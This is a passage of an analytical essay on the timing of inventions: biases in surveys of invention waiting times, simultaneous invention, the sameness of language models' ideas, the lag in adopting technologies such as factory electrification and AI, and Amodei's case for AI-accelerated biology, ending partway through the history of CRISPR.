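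Epidemiologists call this right truncation. A disease's incubation period is the time from infection to symptoms. Early in an outbreak, many infected people have no symptoms yet, so researchers who count only those already ill will mostly include people who fell ill quickly. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of the average incubation period for COVID-19 in early 2020, which was 3.49 days without a correction and 4.69 days with one. The uncorrected figure suggested that a ten-day quarantine would catch 99 per cent of cases, when fourteen days were needed.

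They also describe a related bias in studies that, like Potter's, start from the later event and look back. During a growing outbreak most infections are recent, so the people who fall ill today include too many with short incubation periods. Likewise, if the number of things that people could invent was growing, such a study would include too many inventions with short waits.

A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that every feasible invention has the same arrival rate, and that the number becoming feasible each year grows at a steady rate. Then

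average wait among the inventions made in a given year = 1 ÷ (arrival rate + growth rate)

With an arrival rate of 2 per cent a year, the true average wait is fifty years. If the number of newly feasible inventions also grows by 2 per cent a year, the average in the sample is only 1 ÷ 0.04, or twenty-five years, which is half the true wait. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real growth rate and arrival rates certainly differ between inventions.

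The same reasoning casts doubt on the survey's finding that waits became shorter after 1900. An invention cannot have waited longer than its newest essential part has existed. Bell Laboratories demonstrated the transistor at the end of 1947, and the survey's list ends in 1970, so any device on it that needs transistors waited at most about twenty-two years. Even a device that needed only the vacuum-tube amplifier of 1907 could not have waited more than sixty-three. A wooden tube for listening to the chest needs no recent part, so it could have waited much longer. Electronics would therefore show the shortest waits and medicine the longest even if inventors in both fields were equally quick. Medicine may really have been slower, since testing a drug on people is dangerous, but these figures are not good evidence for it.

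A fairer comparison would follow inventions forward from the dates they became feasible, as Charniga and colleagues recommend for diseases. One could take everything that became feasible in the 1850s, see how much of it existed fifty years later, and do the same for the 1900s. Extending the list past 1970 would help by adding some of the slower inventions. Things that are still unmade would be missing, since nobody can list them.

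The survey suggests that most important technologies that did arrive came quite quickly once they were possible. Tabarrok goes too far when he extends this to most useful technologies. Nalebuff and Ayres think plenty of good ideas remain to be found and Ridley doubts it, but the survey can't settle the matter because it leaves out ideas that haven't been found.

It also leaves out minor inventions. Most inventions on Wikipedia's list offered large rewards, which Crawford expects to shorten the wait. In Potter's earlier count, more than half of them attracted more than one inventor. Minor inventions may well have waited longer, but Potter notes that hardly anyone writes about them, so this would be hard to check.

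### How much the prerequisites explain

Despite these faults, the survey is fairly strong evidence that prerequisites explain most of the timing of major inventions. The problem with recent parts invalidates the comparison between centuries but doesn't weaken this conclusion. A device that could not have waited long because it needed a transistor appeared when it did largely because of when the transistor was invented. Most of the inventions on the list needed something less than a century old, so no amount of cleverness about the final step would have produced them in the Middle Ages.

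Correcting the errors that make waits look too long would also strengthen this conclusion. Requiring a useful device instead of a working one, or allowing time to find the right approach, would make many feasible dates later, so even more inventions would appear within fifty years of becoming feasible.

The longest waits are less certain. Thirty waits of over a century is a lot, and a closer look is unlikely to explain them all away. Inhaled anaesthesia, for instance, still looks about forty years late on a strict count that starts with Davy. But missing a single prerequisite causes the largest errors in long waits, as naval flags and the optical telegraph show, so some of the thirty will probably shrink. The number of late inventions that nobody has made yet could be small or very large.

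### Fifty years is still a long time

A wait of under fifty years is short only by historical standards. Crawford, in The Roots of Progress, considers it normal that more than fifty years passed between Newcomen's steam engine and Watt's, and more than ten between Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin and its development into a drug. He may be right that such gaps need no special explanation, but people kept dying of infections that penicillin could have cured.

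The normal gap can also change. If more inventors or more money doubled the arrival rate of a feasible invention, its expected wait would halve, for example from thirty years to fifteen. The time saved may be larger when one invention is a prerequisite for another, because the waits can add up.

More thinking can't remove the whole wait, because inventors also have to build prototypes, raise money and test things that break. The Wrights, for example, had to make hundreds of glides. But more thinking might shorten the search for the right combination of existing technologies, and there is some early evidence that this search leaves traces in writing. *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (2026) examines pairs of technology codes, the labels that patent offices use to classify inventions, that had never appeared together in a patent before 2020. A language model trained on patents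 helped to forecast which pairs would later appear together, because the language in separate patents had already begun to converge.

Forecasting a combination is much easier than making it work, and most new pairings of patent codes are far less important than the inventions on Potter's list. The signal may also appear only when inventors are already close to making the connection, in which case acting on it would save a few years at most. A better test would be to give engineers the model's most promising unmade pairings and see whether they could build anything useful.

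## What does simultaneous invention show about how scarce ideas are?

The ideas behind historic inventions were usually not scarce by the time somebody acted on them. Potter found independent rivals or forerunners for more than half the inventions on his list. Ordinary patents and papers have far fewer known duplicates, and ideas that nobody is looking for may be even scarcer.

Multiple invention is evidence about how scarce ideas are. If several people independently make the same thing within a few years, losing any one of them would have delayed it only slightly, so it did not depend on one rare mind. An invention that nobody else came close to making may have depended on one.

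Simultaneous invention does not quite show that many people could have had the idea. Newton and Leibniz both found calculus, but neither was an ordinary mathematician. Two successes among ten people who tried would also suggest a much easier discovery than two among ten thousand. The sociologist Robert Merton points out in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that historians usually know who succeeded but not how many others tried and failed. A lone inventor is ambiguous evidence that an idea was scarce, because once an invention is well known, nobody has a reason to make it again.

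### How often does more than one person get there?

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Some were nearly simultaneous, such as the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed designs on the same day in 1876. Others were made decades apart. Gregor Mendel published the laws of heredity in the 1860s, and three botanists found them again in 1900.

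Merton later studied 264 cases with Elinor Barber and came to believe that all discoveries are in principle multiples, and that the ones made only once are "the residual cases, requiring special explanation", as *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes him. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unknown when he died, and other scientists made them again. This is better evidence than a patent race, because nobody could hear of Cavendish's results and stop working on the same problem. But it concerns one man who worked on problems that interested many others.

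In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the law professor Mark Lemley (2011) makes the strongest claim, that almost every significant technology is invented by two or more independent teams at about the same time. He gives two plausible reasons: a new demand sets many people to work on the same problem, and a cheaper or better part makes the same devices feasible for everyone at once. For example, Americans remember Robert Fulton as the inventor of the steamboat, but he had at least seven rivals for the title.

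"Almost all" goes beyond the evidence, though, because a list of multiples can't show how common they are. Lemley also cites research showing that at least 90 per cent of modern patent lawsuits are against people who developed the product independently. But a patent holder can sue only somebody who makes something similar, so that figure excludes every invention that nobody else made.

Potter's count in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* is more informative because he chose the inventions for their importance. He looked for three kinds of duplicate: an earlier description of a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, a serious attempt to build one, and a success or near-success. Of 190 inventions, 105 (55 per cent) had a duplicate of some kind, and 72 (38 per cent) had more than one success or near-success. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of each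 other.

In the other 33 cases, somebody else had the idea for the invention or tried to build it, but did not come close to succeeding. Julius Lilienfeld patented a kind of transistor in 1926, but the materials available then would almost certainly have kept it from working. Bell Laboratories found his patent when it filed its own in 1948. For inventions like these, thinking of a workable idea was easier than building it.

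That leaves 85 inventions with no known duplicate, too many to fit Lemley's claim. Some may have had rivals who left no records. But Potter generally trusted historians who called two efforts independent, and some of those efforts may not have been. Lemley argues that inventions that truly had only one inventor often come from accidents or experimental errors. If so, even an invention that only one person made is poor evidence that it required rare ability.

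### Why ordinary patents have fewer duplicates

Clancy finds much lower rates when he looks at ordinary research. Until 2013 the US patent office gave a patent to whoever had invented first, and it held a formal contest when two applicants claimed the same thing. It decided 1,329 contests between 1998 and 2014. Because a decision takes a few years, Clancy compares these with the roughly 6.3 million successful applications filed between 1996 and 2012. By this measure, only about 0.02 per cent of patents had a rival. In structural biology, where a shared data bank holds nearly every protein structure that teams solve, 2.9 per cent of the proteins had more than one independent discovery.

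These figures cover only people working at about the same time. Over a longer period, Clancy estimates that at most about 8 per cent of patented inventions are reinvented within ten years. In a sample of 1.4 million American patents, examiners cited about 14 per cent over the following decade as grounds for rejecting a later application as not new. Separate data suggest that at most 57 per cent of such rejections cause the whole application to fail, and 57 per cent of 14 per cent gives the 8 per cent estimate.

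Importance explains part of the difference from Potter's figures, because more people look for something obviously worth finding. In structural biology, the most popular group of similar proteins attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical group. Proteins that more than one team had solved also received more citations over the next five years, an average of 26 compared with 17 for those that only one team had solved.

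The two measures also count different things. Potter included failed attempts, set no fixed time limit, and defined inventions broadly. Carl Gustaf de Laval and Charles Parsons built different types of steam turbine in the 1880s, and Potter counts them as one invention made twice. A patent examiner might have seen two inventions, and with a narrow enough definition, every invention is unique. Historians have also searched hard for the rivals of famous inventors, but hardly anyone does this for an ordinary patent.

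Clancy thinks the ideas most likely to be missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. Potter's list includes some of these ideas, such as electrical induction, and its overall share of simultaneous inventions is still high. Clancy calls this weak evidence because he did not count such ideas separately.

### From multiples to waiting times

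A simple model connects how often people duplicate an invention with how long it waits. Suppose that from the feasible date onwards, the arrival rate r stays constant, and that inventors work independently. Then

average waiting time = 1 ÷ r

chance of a second inventor within w years of the first = 1 − e^(−rw)

Here w is how long a second inventor might keep working without hearing of the first. Because r appears in both equations, inventions with many duplicates should also have had short waits. The table shows the results for an easy invention, a hard one, and a group that is four-fifths easy and one-fifth hard.

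| | Arrival rate per year | Average wait | Second inventor within five years | Still not invented after a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.1 | 10 years | 39% | Under 0.01% |
| Hard | 0.002 | 500 years | 1% | 82% |
| Mixed group | 0.1 or 0.002 | 108 years | 32% | 16% |

The mixed group has many multiples and a few very late inventions, so the two can occur together. Half of its inventions appear within about ten years, but the hard ones raise the average to more than a century.

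A single arrival rate can't produce both this many multiples and such long waits. If 38 per cent of inventions had a second inventor within five years and all had the same arrival rate, that rate would be about 0.095 a year. Fewer than one in ten thousand would then wait more than a century, but about thirty of the 166 in Potter's survey of waiting times did. The comparison is rough because his count of multiples has no five-year limit. Even with a ten-year limit, fewer than 1 per cent should have waited that long.

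More than 99 per cent of the multiples in the mixed group come from the easy inventions, so a count of multiples mostly reflects ideas that people would soon have found anyway. The count would be almost the same whether the hard inventions took five hundred years or five thousand.

Some direct evidence suggests that rates differ. Merton and later researchers modelled the number of independent discoverers with a Poisson distribution, which applies if every discovery has the same expected number. If that number were one, fewer than one discovery in ten thousand would have seven or more discoverers, as stainless steel did. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) examined four collections of 264 to 1,434 cases. In all four, many more discoveries had a large number of discoverers than a Poisson distribution predicts.

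Unequal arrival rates would explain that, but so would discoverers who were not really independent. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) reports a check of 80 scientific papers for simultaneous discoveries. In 34, the authors acknowledged an independent discovery of the same thing. Another 30 came from authors who had spread one finding over several publications.

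### What the 8 per cent figure implies

Clancy's estimate for patents can go into the same model. If 8 per cent of inventions get reinvented within ten years, then

r = −ln(1 − 0.08) ÷ 10 ≈ 0.0083 per year

which gives an average wait of about 120 years. Taken literally, a typical patented invention would have arrived more than a century later without its inventor.

The 120-year wait is probably too long, because people stop trying once a patent exists. An engineer who finds the patent in a search moves on to something else and never appears in the figures. If four out of five potential reinventors gave up, the true rate would be five times higher and the wait only 24 years. But some of the rejected applicants may have seen the original invention and tried to patent a variation, which would make the true wait longer. Nobody knows how large either group is, so 120 years is only a rough guide.

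Communities that cannot hear about each other's work avoid the first problem. Clancy describes how Soviet and American mathematics developed partly separately during the Cold War. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for twenty years. He had asked everyone in America who seemed likely to know, but Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. This is only one story, but it suggests that one group of experts can go decades without finding an idea that another group could find.

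The model's weakest assumption is that the arrival rate stays constant. Crawford Long and William Morton first used ether in surgery independently and only four years apart, which suggests a high arrival rate and a short wait. Yet inhaled anaesthesia was already about forty years late, because hardly anyone had been looking for it. Simultaneous invention is evidence that an idea was easy to find at the time, but it may have been just as easy to find decades earlier, when few people were trying.

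### Would ten times as many searchers find things ten times sooner?

If n people search independently and each has the same chance s of success per year, the arrival rate is n × s. Ten times as many people would cut the average wait to a tenth, from 500 years to 50 for the hard invention in the table and from ten years to one for the easy one. Greater ability has the same effect as more people. Merton argued that a scientist of genius does the work of many less talented ones, who together would eventually have made the same discoveries.

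The tenfold gain depends on the searchers being independent. Inventors of human-powered vehicles spent four centuries improving carriages, and ten times as many people with the same fixed idea would mostly have built more carriages. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (2026) describes the general problem that a group of people who rely on the same sources has fewer separate chances of success than it has members.

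Extra people also can't always divide up the work. *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (2026) distinguishes searches through many separate candidates, where more searchers help, from searches in which each step depends on the last, where they don't. A chemist with a thousand compounds to test could use a hundred assistants, but they would have helped Hanaoka much less, because he spent about twenty years adjusting his anaesthetic based on earlier trials.

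The historical evidence is inconclusive about how much extra searchers help. The number of scientists and engineers grew enormously between 1800 and 1970. If many more of them had been working on each problem, multiples should have become more common, but Potter found little change in their frequency. Perhaps the extra people spread out over new problems, or the problems became harder. News also travelled faster, which would have left a second inventor less time to finish before hearing of the first. In the model, doubling r and halving w halves the waits but leaves the share of multiples unchanged.

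### How alike are the ideas of language models?

Copies of a language model are the cheapest extra searchers available, so it matters how independent they are. On a problem with a clear test of success, repeated attempts by one model can behave much as the equations predict. For one programming problem, *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) reports that the logarithm of the chance of failure fell almost in a straight line as the budget for independent attempts grew, as it would if solutions arrived at a constant rate.

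Copies of an AI that work side by side can still waste effort. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which four AI agents worked on the same piece of software and shared their notes. Within 13 minutes, two of them had each written the same two features. In both cases, the second version did not improve the best score.

The best-known evidence that AI models give similar answers to open-ended questions comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, fifty times each, and most of the answers compared time to a river. Across a hundred open-ended requests, the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where identical texts score 1. A program calculates these scores by turning each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists.

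Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same question will be somewhat alike, and that Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs from the original study did so two to three times as often, so the objection does not account for all of the similarity.

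*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) has since supplied the missing comparison between people and models. The average similarity score was 0.657 for answers from different people, 0.750 for answers from different models, and 0.857 for repeated answers from one model. Models seem to be more alike than people are, and using several models recovers some of the lost variety. But the scores also reflect shared style, so the models' ideas may differ more than their wording does.

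Studies of ideas for products and research suggest the same thing. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) note in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* that ideas from separate sessions with a model tend to be less varied than ideas from separate people. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which 12 models from four providers came up with similar hypotheses in two natural sciences.

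For *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave nine models the earlier work that had probably inspired each of 11,683 published papers, and asked for a new idea each time. Between 47 and 64 per cent of the models' ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12 per cent of the human ones. Part of this difference arose because the researchers told the models to look for gaps across the papers they were given, whereas the human authors had no such instruction.

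If the preference is real, it might help with some late inventions more than others. The maser combined quantum mechanics with radio engineering, so a searcher that habitually connects fields might have proposed it early. Inventing the flying shuttle meant questioning a way of working that weavers had taken for granted for centuries, and no set of earlier papers would have led a searcher to it.

### How much the sameness costs

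Research on forecasting puts a number on the loss. Forecasters are useful together because their separate mistakes partly cancel out. If the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ, then n of them are worth

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A thousand would be worth only about 1.5. Mixing companies may not help much: *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions.

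Some of this correlation may reflect how hard the questions are rather than how the models work. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models will look dependent if both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, even if neither influences the other. People also tend to fail on hard questions.

If the same discount applied to invention, ten times as many searchers would shorten a 500-year wait to only about 350 years. That is probably too pessimistic. A group forecast averages everyone's answers, so one correct outlier barely changes the result, whereas a search needs only one success. Suppose a model proposes the right approach once in a thousand attempts and something conventional the rest of the time. Its answers would look nearly identical, yet a thousand independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of including the right one.

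This works only if the model sometimes proposes the right approach and somebody can recognise it. Checking a thousand suggestions for a loom would be tedious, and people would die if the suggestions were anaesthetics. Schaeffer and colleagues' data are mixed on how often models give unusual answers. About 80 per cent of the answers about time used a river, and the rest contained dozens of other comparisons. But most of the rare comparisons appeared only when a model offered several metaphors at once, and when it chose just one, the river's share rose to 85 per cent. Changing the instructions reliably made the answers more varied, so some of the sameness is easy to remove.

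Sameness also matters less when the copies work on different problems. *Stateless Language Agents* addresses duplicated work by having one agent assign tasks to the others, and the same could be done for neglected inventions. If the flying shuttle was late because nobody was looking for a better way to weave, one competent searcher might have been enough, and a second who thought exactly alike could have worked on ploughs. Somebody would still have to list the problems, and a list written by the same model might leave out the ones that nobody had noticed.

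## How much of the delay comes after the invention exists?

For a major technology, the delay after invention is often about as long as the delay before it. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates that countries adopted major technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. In Potter's survey, most inventions appeared within 50 years of becoming feasible.

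An invention usually changes little until engineers improve it, manufacturers make it cheaply and people reorganise their work around it. Early steam engines moved back and forth, which suited pumps but not mills, so the best way to run a factory with one was to pump water to turn a waterwheel. The Roots of Progress also describes how railways at first increased the number of horses in America, because people needed horses to carry goods to and from the stations.

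### Measuring the lag

Few countries recorded when they first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn infer the date from how its use grew. In their model, growth is fast just after a technology arrives, because each new version adds a lot to a small range, and then it slows. Leaving out adjustments for income, the formula is

log of use = a + b × t + c × ln(t − T)

where t is the year, T is the year the technology arrived, and a reflects how heavily the country uses it. The last term adds c ÷ (t − T) to the yearly growth rate, so the boost is ten times as large five years after arrival as it is fifty years after. If growth is still slowing sharply, the technology probably arrived recently. Comin and Hobijn estimate b and c from American data and apply them to every country.

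A draft by Comin and Hobijn (2008) dates the arrival of steam and motor merchant ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The American lag was 25 years, counting from a 1788 steamboat patent.

The data cover 15 technologies in 166 countries from 1820 to 2003. In the draft, the average lag was 47 years but the median was only 35, because some very slow cases raise the average. Nearly a third of the 1,278 country-technology pairs had an estimated arrival date more than ten years before the invention existed, so Comin and Hobijn dropped them. Dropping only dates that were too early probably makes the average lag a little too long.

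These lags end when a technology arrives in a country, which can be long before most people there use it. But the average includes many poor countries, and the lag was much shorter in the United States and Britain. The average is therefore a poor guide to how long an invention takes to change a leading country's economy, and the electrification of American factories is a better one.

### Why one big motor changed little

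The economic historian Paul David popularized this case as an explanation of why a major technology can take decades to raise productivity. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the engineering. In a typical steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, no matter how many machines were in use. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and a breakdown could stop the whole plant.

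A factory probably first used an electric motor to drive machinery in 1883. Early adopters usually replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a Connecticut textile mill, one motor drove 1,200 looms. Switching to a motor let factories use power from a distant river, but it did little to improve work on the factory floor.

The next system, group drive, used several motors, each turning a short shaft for one group of machines. It typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. But energy was about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of production, so this would have reduced total cost by at most about 0.75 per cent.

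The larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Without overhead shafts, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, install cranes to move materials, and let in more light. Workers could adjust the speed of each machine, and a faulty motor stopped only one of them. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 to 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers, which means each product needed 17 to 23 per cent less labour and equipment. These figures may be too high, because Crocker had co-founded a company that made electric motors and satisfied customers were probably more likely to report their results. Even a quarter of that gain would probably have been worth more than the coal saved.

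Electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the power capacity for factory machinery in 1899. Their share reached about 25 per cent in 1909, 53 per cent in 1919 and 78 per cent in 1929. Unit drive became the most common arrangement only after the First World War.

*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes much of the delay to old factories that still worked. Replacing them did not pay until electricity from utilities became much cheaper, between about 1914 and 1917. An investment boom in the 1920s then gave firms a reason to build new factories. Many of these had a single storey, so materials could move through them in a straight line.

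For about three decades before 1919, American manufacturing output grew less than 1 per cent a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 the difference was more than 5 per cent a year. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a general cause. Electricity was one such cause, but employers also had a strong reason to use labour better, because mass immigration had ended and industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher relative to prices than a decade earlier.

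A missing idea explains part of the forty-year delay. In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding complained that manufacturers did not yet see electricity as a way to distribute power inside a factory. By 1904 most observers expected individual motors to eventually drive nearly all large tools, so a lack of insight was probably a limit only in the first twenty years. Manufacturers also lacked suitable equipment in those years. Cheap alternating-current motors went on sale only in 1892 and could not easily change speed, and toolmakers were still designing most of their machines for belts.

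### Could better thinking have shortened it?

Thinking probably helps most with cost, because making a device cheaper is largely an engineering problem. James Watt's separate condenser saved fuel, and high-pressure steam made engines light enough for locomotives. But some costs fall only as production grows. Large steam turbines made cheaper electricity than small ones, but a utility needed many customers before it could afford one. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's electricity company, gained those customers by merging small utilities.

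Buildings and equipment are harder to hurry. Suppose that factories last forty years, that their ages are evenly spread, and that owners change the layout only when they rebuild. Then 2.5 per cent of factories convert each year, and half still have the old layout after twenty years. A better design would make it more worthwhile to rebuild early, and a clever engineer might find a cheap way to convert an old plant. Somebody would still have to pay for the work and do it. Cars needed roads, petrol stations and repair shops, as Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) point out in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*

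Reorganising work is mostly a planning problem, and at least one utility did the planning for its customers. In 1905 Detroit Edison announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and provide the engineering and installation for free. Unlike electric motors, AI systems could themselves advise thousands of firms at once, including on how to use AI. This is one reason to expect AI to spread faster than motors did.

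Training would take less time with better teaching, but workers would still need practice, and a plan that works in one factory may fail in another. In an earlier study, Comin and Hobijn found that the most important influences on how fast a country adopted technologies were its people's education and skills, its type of government, its openness to trade and its use of the technologies that came before.

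More thinking helps least when progress depends on other people's agreement. American utilities could build their large networks partly because political changes had freed them from regulation by individual towns. Better analysis might have produced a good set of rules sooner, but politicians would still have had to agree to them. Customers may also see little reason to adopt an invention, as with wheeled suitcases.

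People who oppose a technology may understand it well. The weavers who drove John Kay to France knew that his shuttle could threaten their jobs. Established companies can resist more quietly, through political connections. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the American think tank EIG, cites research showing that market leaders are more likely to have such connections and much less likely to innovate. More intelligence could help a government design fair compensation for people harmed by a new technology, but those people could also use it to defend their position.

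### Have the lags become shorter?

Comin and Hobijn found that for every ten years later a technology was invented, its adoption lag was on average 4.3 years shorter. Fink and colleagues have since applied a similar method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The table shows some of their estimates.

| Technology | Invention date they use | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
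| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 years |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

Part of the trend comes from the choice of dates. Fink and colleagues date 4G from its commercial launch in Norway, which leaves out the years of refinement before it. But they date solar power from the first silicon cell at Bell Laboratories, which was far too expensive to supply a town.

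Newer technologies have also had less time to show long lags, the same bias that affects Potter's survey. Comin and Hobijn's data end in 2003, and they used only countries with more than ten yearly figures for a technology. If the internet dates from 1983, the longest internet lag their sample could include is about ten years.

Neither problem explains the earlier decline. Cars have been around for more than a century, so long lags had time to appear, but their average lag was 39 years, compared with 119 for ships. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found a similar trend using a different measure. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, they report that differences between countries in their use of a technology shrank three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. Lags have therefore very probably shortened, but less than the newest figures suggest.

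In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that software typically takes twenty years or more to reach wide use, and that reshaping an economy takes more than fifty. When a reader suggested that these periods were getting shorter, he replied that people always make the mistake of thinking their own time is different. That is a fair warning about hype, but the lags did get shorter in two centuries of data.

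Evidence about companies supports him better. EIG cites research suggesting that ideas now spread more slowly from the most productive American firms to the rest. A technology can reach a country within a few years and still be very useful to only a few of its firms.

### How far has AI spread?

By late 2026, about four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, many American workers used AI at work, but most did not use it regularly. The table combines a Census Bureau figure reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) with surveys described in *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) and *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026).

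| Measure | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US workplaces using AI in any business function | 25% | Lichtenberg |
| US workers using AI for work at least monthly | 45% | Lazer and colleagues |
| US workers who do so and say it saves them at least an hour a week | 33% | Lazer and colleagues |
| US employees using AI at least weekly | 28% | Chalfant |

AI use can be much lower as a share of workplaces than as a share of employees, because most workplaces are small and growth in AI use has slowed among those with fewer than ten employees. In computing and publishing, more than 60 per cent of workplaces use AI. The Census Bureau widened its question in November 2025, so its latest figure isn't directly comparable with earlier ones, but it is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months before.

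The Census figure for AI and the figure for electricity in factories measure different things, so they don't by themselves show that AI has spread much faster. The Census figure counts any workplace that uses AI at all, while the electricity figure is the share of factory power that motors provided, which was less than 5 per cent sixteen years after the first motor. By the Census standard, a factory that used a single motor to turn its old shafts would have counted the same as one redesigned around unit drive.

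Much of today's AI use may resemble that single motor. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reports that frequent users told the polling company Gallup they spend less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in collaboration. A few workers may have gone further. Lazer and colleagues found that 9 per cent of workers said AI saved them at least eight hours a week, and this group accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. These are workers' own estimates, and they don't show what people did with the time. Comparing users with non-users would not settle the question either, because Jones (2026) notes in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that AI users are more likely to have good jobs already.

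Output per worker is a better measure than workers' own estimates, and Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reports that it is rising fast in a few American industries that use AI heavily. But payrolls in those industries are shrinking, and output per worker can also rise when a firm drops its least productive work. Larger changes may come later and in bursts, because companies have historically waited for economic downturns to make layoffs from automation, according to Goldman Sachs research described in Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026).

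A more informative survey would ask firms whether they have removed steps, merged departments or redesigned products because of AI. Factories gained most from electricity when their owners made similar changes.

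## Do late discoveries show that more intelligence would speed up science?

Late discoveries are weaker evidence than they seem that more intelligence would speed up science. Dario Amodei, who makes the best-known argument from them, thinks AI could speed up major discoveries in biology at least tenfold. His main example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which arrived 25 years after biologists first saw part of it in a bacterium. For most of that time, biologists lacked the data and experimental results they needed, though better thinking could probably have saved a few years.

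### Amodei's argument

Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. It has no body, but it can order materials, control laboratory robots and tell people which experiments to run. To estimate how much it would speed up biology, he relies on five premises about past discoveries:

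1. A few discoveries drive most of the progress. Biology makes about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, and together these arguably account for more than half of its progress.
2. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill and not luck.
3. Many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s, he writes, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Other discoveries, such as mRNA vaccines, waited because the scientific community did not support them.
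4. Successful projects were often small or began as afterthoughts, so ingenuity mattered as well as money.
5. Many of the discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so people could work on them at the same time.

He concludes that scientists who were smarter or better at connecting existing knowledge could make hundreds of such discoveries now. If so, talent is what limits progress, and AI could bring the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years.

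Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells AI, so he has a financial interest in the conclusion that a shortage of intelligence slows science. But he has also worked in biology and neuroscience, calls his figures guesses, and lists factors that would limit even a very intelligent AI.

Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments have to be run one after another. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. In chaotic systems, small errors grow exponentially. If an error grows tenfold every week, measuring the starting point ten times as precisely extends the forecast by only one week. Laws, habits and governments also slow progress, and physics limits what is possible.

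Amodei expects AI to work around many of these limits eventually, for example by inventing cell tests to replace animal tests. He still doubts that it could make a century of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and few work the first time.

If a discovery had to wait for data or for an experiment, it was delayed by one of the limits he lists, so its lateness does not show that talent was scarce.

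### Why CRISPR took 25 years

Many bacteria store short pieces of DNA from viruses that have attacked them. The pieces, called spacers, sit between copies of a repeated sequence. The bacterium copies each spacer into RNA, a molecule similar to DNA. The RNA guides a protein to matching DNA, and the protein cuts it. Biologists can supply RNA that matches a gene of their choice, so that the protein cuts that gene. They can then change the gene as the cell repairs the cut.

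*Nucleotide sequence of the iap gene, responsible for alkaline phosphatase isozyme conversion* (1987) was the first paper to describe the repeats, although its main subject was something else. Its lead author, Yoshizumi Ishino, later wrote *History of CRISPR-Cas from Encounter with a Mysterious Repeated Sequence* with two colleagues (Ishino, Krupovic and Forterre, 2018). They write that reading the repeated stretch accurately took several months, a job that now takes a day. They think its function was hardly possible to predict at the time, because biologists had sequenced too little DNA, especially from viruses and other genetic elements that move between cells.

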